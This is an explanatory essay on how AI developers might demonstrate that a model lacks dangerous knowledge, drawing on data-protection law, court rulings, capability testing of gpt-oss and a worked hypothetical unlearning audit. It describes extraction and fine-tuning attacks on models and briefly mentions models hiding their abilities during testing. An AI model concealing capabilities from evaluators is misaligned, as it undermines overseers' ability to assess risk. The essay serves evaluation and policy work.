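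The rule does not set a number for "very small". According to 2012 guidance from the US health department, no single figure suits every case, because the risk depends on the data and on who will receive it. This leaves room for judgement, but two experts could reach different verdicts on the same data. The written analysis at least lets others check how the expert reached the verdict.

Similarly, a developer can either remove every document on a list, which is easy to check but may miss something, or ask experts to estimate the remaining risk.

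### When a model counts as anonymous

The standard closest to a test for absent knowledge is in Opinion 28/2024 from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators. The board considered whether a model trained on personal data is itself personal data. It decided that this depends on the model, because information about people may remain "absorbed" in the weights and may be recoverable.

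A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data directly from it and the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, intentionally or not, are both insignificant for every person whose data was used in training. Regulators must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, time and available technology.

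The words "for any data subject" mean that a model fails if it exposes even one person, however well it protects everyone else. The equivalent rule for dangerous knowledge would require the developer to consider each dangerous fact separately.

The EDPB lists the attacks that a developer's tests might cover:

- membership inference, and attribute inference, which tries to work out a private detail about someone
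- exfiltration, or getting data out of the model
- regurgitation of training data
- model inversion, which works backwards from a model's behaviour to the data behind it
- reconstruction

Passing tests against well-known attacks is evidence of resistance to those attacks only. Regulators may expect less testing of a model that only employees can use than of one open to the public. They also have to consider what someone could do with direct access to the model, so filtering its answers is not enough.

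Under the opinion, regulators should ideally see documentation of the training data's sources (including web addresses), what the developer did to limit personal data from each source, and which attackers it considered. The documentation should also cover who tested the model, when, how and with what results, and give a theoretical argument for why the model should resist attack. That argument might include the ratio of training data to weights, since a model with many weights and little data has more room to memorise.

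If a regulator cannot confirm from all this that the measures worked, it may conclude, without first extracting anyone's data, that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

In July 2026 the board adopted *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* as a draft, with consultation open until 30 October (Inside Privacy, *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation*, 2026). The draft mainly concerns datasets, but under Opinion 28/2024 regulators should use the board's latest guidance when they assess models. The draft's test is whether an attacker could isolate one person's record, link it to other data or infer something about the person. Data is anonymous if an attacker could do none of these things, and otherwise needs further analysis.

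Several of its rules would suit an audit for dangerous knowledge. The likelihood of identification must be insignificant in practice but need not be zero. An organisation should be wary of arguing that nobody has a motive, because motives are hard to prove and can change. If the recipient could easily hire someone to carry out an attack, the attack counts as one the recipient might use. A contract that forbids an attack can supplement technical protection but not replace it.

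Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) explains that, under the draft, the same data can be anonymous for one holder and personal for another. The same reasoning applies to a model's suppressed knowledge, which someone with the weights can reach even if an ordinary user cannot.

### Two courts on what a model contains

In November 2025 courts in London and Munich ruled, a week apart, on whether an AI model contained copyrighted works.

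GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, brought the Munich case against OpenAI. Simple prompts had led ChatGPT to produce the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. OpenAI argued that its models do not store particular texts but only reflect what they learned from the training data as a whole. The regional court compared the outputs with the lyrics in the training data and found the lyrics too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. It held that the models contained copies, even though the lyrics existed only as probabilities spread across the weights. The ruling was open to appeal.

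In London, the photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI over its image generator, Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its main claims about training and outputs during the case. The remaining copyright question was whether the model itself was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the UK. The High Court held that it was not, because the model did not store or reproduce Getty's pictures and never had. The judge later gave Getty permission to appeal on this point.

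The rulings conflict less over evidence than they seem to. The Munich court had long matching outputs, which extraction researchers also accept as proof. The London court did not have to weigh failed extraction attempts, because Getty did not argue that the weights contained copies of its photographs.

Neither ruling gives a developer a way to prove that knowledge is absent. Stable Diffusion had learned enough about Getty's watermarks to imitate them in some of its pictures, and the judge found limited trademark infringement. A model can therefore contain no copies in the legal sense and still have learned from the works, and that learning is what matters for weapons knowledge.

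### When developers cannot rule a capability out

Rules for dangerous capabilities are more recent and mostly concern what a model can do, whatever it was trained on. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a document companies can use voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety chapter, makers of the most advanced models should test them with at least state-of-the-art elicitation, meaning techniques such as fine-tuning, better prompts and added tools that bring out the most a model can do. For misuse risks, testers should match what realistic attackers could achieve. They should also guard against models hiding their abilities during testing.

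A company does not meet this standard by asking a few plain questions and reporting a low score. The code also calls for independent outside evaluators in most cases.

Before OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, it tested what an attacker could do with them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking. For biology, the company trained it on tasks related to creating a threat and let it browse the web. The fine-tuned model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. It may have slightly increased the biology capabilities available from open models.

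Training the model to be more dangerous was a much harder test than asking the released model questions, and OpenAI had more training expertise than most attackers. But later attackers may have better methods, and they can keep trying for as long as copies of the model exist. The test did not support a claim of absence, since the larger gpt-oss model did well on the WMDP biology questions even before this training. OpenAI did not use the test to make such a claim. It argued for release on the grounds that even a version deliberately made more dangerous would add little to the danger from existing models.

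Some developers have added safeguards because they could not show that a capability was missing. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against weapons misuse. It had not established that the model was dangerous enough to require them, but it could not clearly rule this out as it had for earlier models. Two months later, OpenAI did much the same for ChatGPT agent, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

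The effect of an unclear test result depends on whether a developer requires proof of danger or proof of safety. Suppose a score above 60% would show that a model is dangerous, a score below 40% would show that it is safe, and the model scores 50%. A developer that adds safeguards only after proof of danger would release the model without them, while one that removes safeguards only after proof of safety would keep them. A weak test therefore benefits the developer under the first policy, whereas the second policy gives the developer a reason to improve its tests.

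### A scale of claims

"The model lacks this knowledge" can mean several things, and each needs different evidence. The table lists four claims a developer could make instead, ordered roughly from easiest to hardest to support.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What may still be true |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave no correct answer under named attacks | A description of the attacks, the number of attempts, and a positive control | Another attack or a little fine-tuning brings the knowledge out |
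| Attackers recover no more than from a reference model, within a stated budget | The same prompts and fine-tuning on both models, at several learning rates, with the full cost | The reference model knows some of the facts too, or a larger budget reveals a difference |
| No listed source was in the training data | Records for every stage of training and for any teacher models, and an estimate of what the list misses | The model learned the facts from an unlisted source or inferred them |
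| The listed records had at most a stated influence on the model | A proof, the value of ε for all the records together, and a check that the code matches the proof | The model learned the facts from records outside the list |

A claim lower in the table does not always mean a safer model. A developer could prove that 20 listed documents had almost no influence on a model that learned the same facts from a textbook. The proof would be valid, but an attacker could still get those facts from the model. Conversely, a model might reveal nothing hazardous to anyone who sends prompts, even if its training data contained a lot of hazardous text.

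For a model with public weights, training records and a comparison with a reference model complement each other: the records cover how the dangerous knowledge could have entered the model, and the comparison may reveal sources the records missed. With either kind of evidence, the developer should report how many of the dangerous facts the model can produce, because matching a reference model is not reassuring if the reference can produce too many of them.

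### An invented audit

Suppose a developer trained a model on general web text, saved a copy, and then continued training on a large technical library. The developer later discovered that the library included 300 documents on a hazardous subject, and used an unlearning method to remove what the model had learned from them. It now wants to publish the weights and announce that the model lacks this knowledge.

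The auditor goes back to the saved copy and repeats the rest of the training twice without the 300 documents. This produces two reference models with far less compute than training from scratch. The auditor uses one to choose 100 facts from the documents that the model cannot state, and keeps the other for the comparison. Using the same model for both would be unfair to the developer, because the auditor would have chosen questions which that model happened to fail.

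The auditor first tries four kinds of prompt attack, making a total of 30 attempts to extract each fact. None of the 3,000 attempts succeeds. The same attacks recover 40 of 50 harmless facts that the developer has hidden in a control model but not removed. The developer can therefore claim that the model gave no correct answer under these attacks. But 30 failures on any one fact are consistent with a success rate of about 10%, and the attacks missed a fifth of the facts hidden in the control model.

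Next, the auditor fine-tunes both models on 80 of the facts, tests them on the other 20, and rotates the groups until every fact has been tested. The budget is $5,000 for each model, spread over several learning rates. The unlearned model gives 9 of the 100 facts when they are left out of the fine-tuning. The reference model gives 2, both among those 9.

A score of 9% sounds low, but the difference is unlikely to be luck. Seven facts separate the models, and all seven favour the unlearned one. If each had been equally likely to favour either model, the chance of this would be

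(1/2)^7 = 1/128, or about 0.8%.

The auditor concludes that the unlearned model has kept some knowledge from the documents. The developer cannot claim that attackers recover no more from it than from a reference model, and should not publish its weights with the claim that it lacks the knowledge.

An easy remedy here is to publish one of the reference models instead. The auditor checks the training records and confirms that none of the 300 documents was used at any stage. To test the list, the auditor searches the original library by a different method and finds 60 hazardous documents, of which 57 are on the list. The list therefore covers about 95% of such documents, which suggests a total of about 316. The developer probably missed about 16, all of which were still in the reference models' training data, and the auditor has identified only 3 of them.

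The developer can truthfully say that no listed source was in the training data, but not that the model knows none of the 100 facts, because the model gave two of them after fine-tuning. The auditor finds one of the two in a textbook not on the list. The auditor cannot find the other in any document, so the model may have inferred it. Subject experts must now decide whether the two facts would materially help an attacker.

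A proof would add little, because a guarantee of ε = 0.1 for each document would set no useful limit for all 300 together. It also would not cover the textbook or the about 16 documents missing from the list.

If the developer wanted to offer the model only through its own website, the original unlearned version might be acceptable, because the prompt attacks failed, customers could not fine-tune the model, and the developer could watch for new attacks. The developer should then describe the knowledge as hard to extract, because the fine-tuning test showed that some of it was still there.

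### How much doubt is acceptable

How much doubt is acceptable depends on what happens if the claim is wrong. Suppose releasing a model would, on average, do 1,000 times as much harm as good if the model contained a certain fact. Releasing it is then worthwhile only if the chance that it contains the fact is below about one in 1,000.

Attacks alone will rarely get the chance that low. Let p be the chance, before a test, that the model has the fact, and let w be the test's power to find it. If the test finds nothing, the chance becomes

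p(1 − w) ÷ [p(1 − w) + (1 − p)].

Suppose experts put the chance that a model has the dangerous knowledge at 50%, and a test detects such knowledge 80% of the time when it is present. One test that finds nothing lowers the chance to about 17%, and a second lowers it to 4%. Getting below one in 1,000 takes five such tests, and each must be able to miss the knowledge for different reasons from the others. An auditor is unlikely to have five tests that independent.

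Training records can supply much of the evidence that a model lacks dangerous knowledge. If good records lower the estimated chance that the model has the knowledge to 1% before testing, one test that fails to find it lowers that chance to 0.2%, and two independent failures lower it to 0.04%. These figures are only as reliable as the experts' starting estimate, which may have little basis. Still, a developer with no records would start from a higher estimate and so need much more evidence from attacks.

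Publishing the weights raises the standard further, because the developer cannot recall them and has to allow for every attack invented while copies are in use. The auditor should therefore test with a larger budget than today's attackers are likely to have, and treat a narrow pass as a failure.

### When a claim should expire

Every claim in the table depends on how good current attacks are and on the model staying the same. The EDPB notes in its draft guidelines that identification usually becomes easier over time, as techniques improve and more data becomes available. Anonymous data can become personal again, and whoever holds it is then responsible for how they use it. Some experts who assess US health data put an end date on their certificates for the same reason.

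The ICO gives an example of a public authority that answered the same request for statistics three years in a row, then refused in the fourth. By then the programme had fewer participants, a high-profile event had given people a motive to identify them, and press reports had made identifying them easier.

A claim that a model lacks dangerous knowledge could expire a set time after testing, such as a year. It could expire sooner after events such as the discovery of a new type of attack that works on similar models, further training, the addition of a search tool, or a decision to give more people access. Once the claim expired, a hosted model would need a new test or stronger safeguards.

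An expiry date on a claim of absence is less useful for open weights. The developer can withdraw the claim, and people who rely on it can take precautions, but the downloaded copies will keep working. A developer who expects a claim to last only a year should be reluctant to base a permanent release on it.

### Who should have to prove it

Under the EDPB's approach, the developer must show that its model is anonymous. There is a good practical argument for applying the same rule to dangerous knowledge. The developer has the training records, the weights and the earlier versions needed for a reference model, and it profits from the release. An outsider can refute a claim of absence by extracting a fact, but cannot inspect data the developer keeps secret.

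It can also make sense to require proof from the side that claims a risk. Tudor and colleagues describe a dispute that began in 2005, when the ProLife Alliance asked the UK health department for detailed abortion statistics. The department refused to release counts below ten because someone might identify the women. In 2011 the High Court found that the figures were not personal data, partly because the department had no practical evidence that anyone could use them to identify a person. The public had a right to the information, so the department had to show a real risk to withhold it.

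AI developers can make a similar argument, since open models help researchers and small companies, and critics can always imagine another attack. But a mistake about a model could do much more harm. The abortion figures could have done serious harm, but only to the women they described, while knowledge of a biological weapon might help someone kill many people.

One reasonable way to divide the burden of proof would be to require the developer to provide the records, the reference comparison and access for auditors, so that it could not rely on secrecy. A critic who wanted more evidence would then have to name a realistic attacker, an untested method or a missing source, and could not block a release indefinitely by pointing out that no test is perfect.

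### The case against demanding too much

Large companies can afford to meet a strict standard more easily than small ones. Few developers could train the many comparison models that the best membership attacks need, and even the hypothetical audit relied on a copy of the model saved at the right point in training. A university laboratory that releases a small model might have neither the copy nor the records, although its model may be much less dangerous than a commercial one.

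Developers who have to lower a model's test scores may also remove too much knowledge. Unlearning damaged basic virology in Ko and colleagues' tests, and a strict filter discards harmless biology. A doctor or vaccine researcher might need that knowledge and may never find out why the model gives them poor answers.

No developer can prove that a large model would resist every future attack, or that it could not infer a dangerous fact from ordinary chemistry. If regulators demanded such proof, they would in effect ban open models. Developers might also stop publishing imperfect evidence if it could only count against them. The ICO and the EDPB avoid setting an impossible standard by considering the means that people are reasonably likely to use and ignoring purely theoretical risks.

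Another objection is that removing knowledge from one model achieves little if an attacker can get the same help from another. OpenAI relied partly on this comparison when it released gpt-oss. The objection is fair for any single release, but if each new model may be slightly more dangerous than the best one already available, a series of releases can greatly increase risk without any of them failing the test. A fixed limit on the help a model may give avoids this problem.

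A developer that cannot meet the standard for absence can still deploy the model if it assumes that the knowledge is present, keeps the weights private, and relies on safeguards that it can monitor and repair. Anthropic and OpenAI did this when they could not rule out dangerous capabilities. The safeguards may fail, so they need separate testing.
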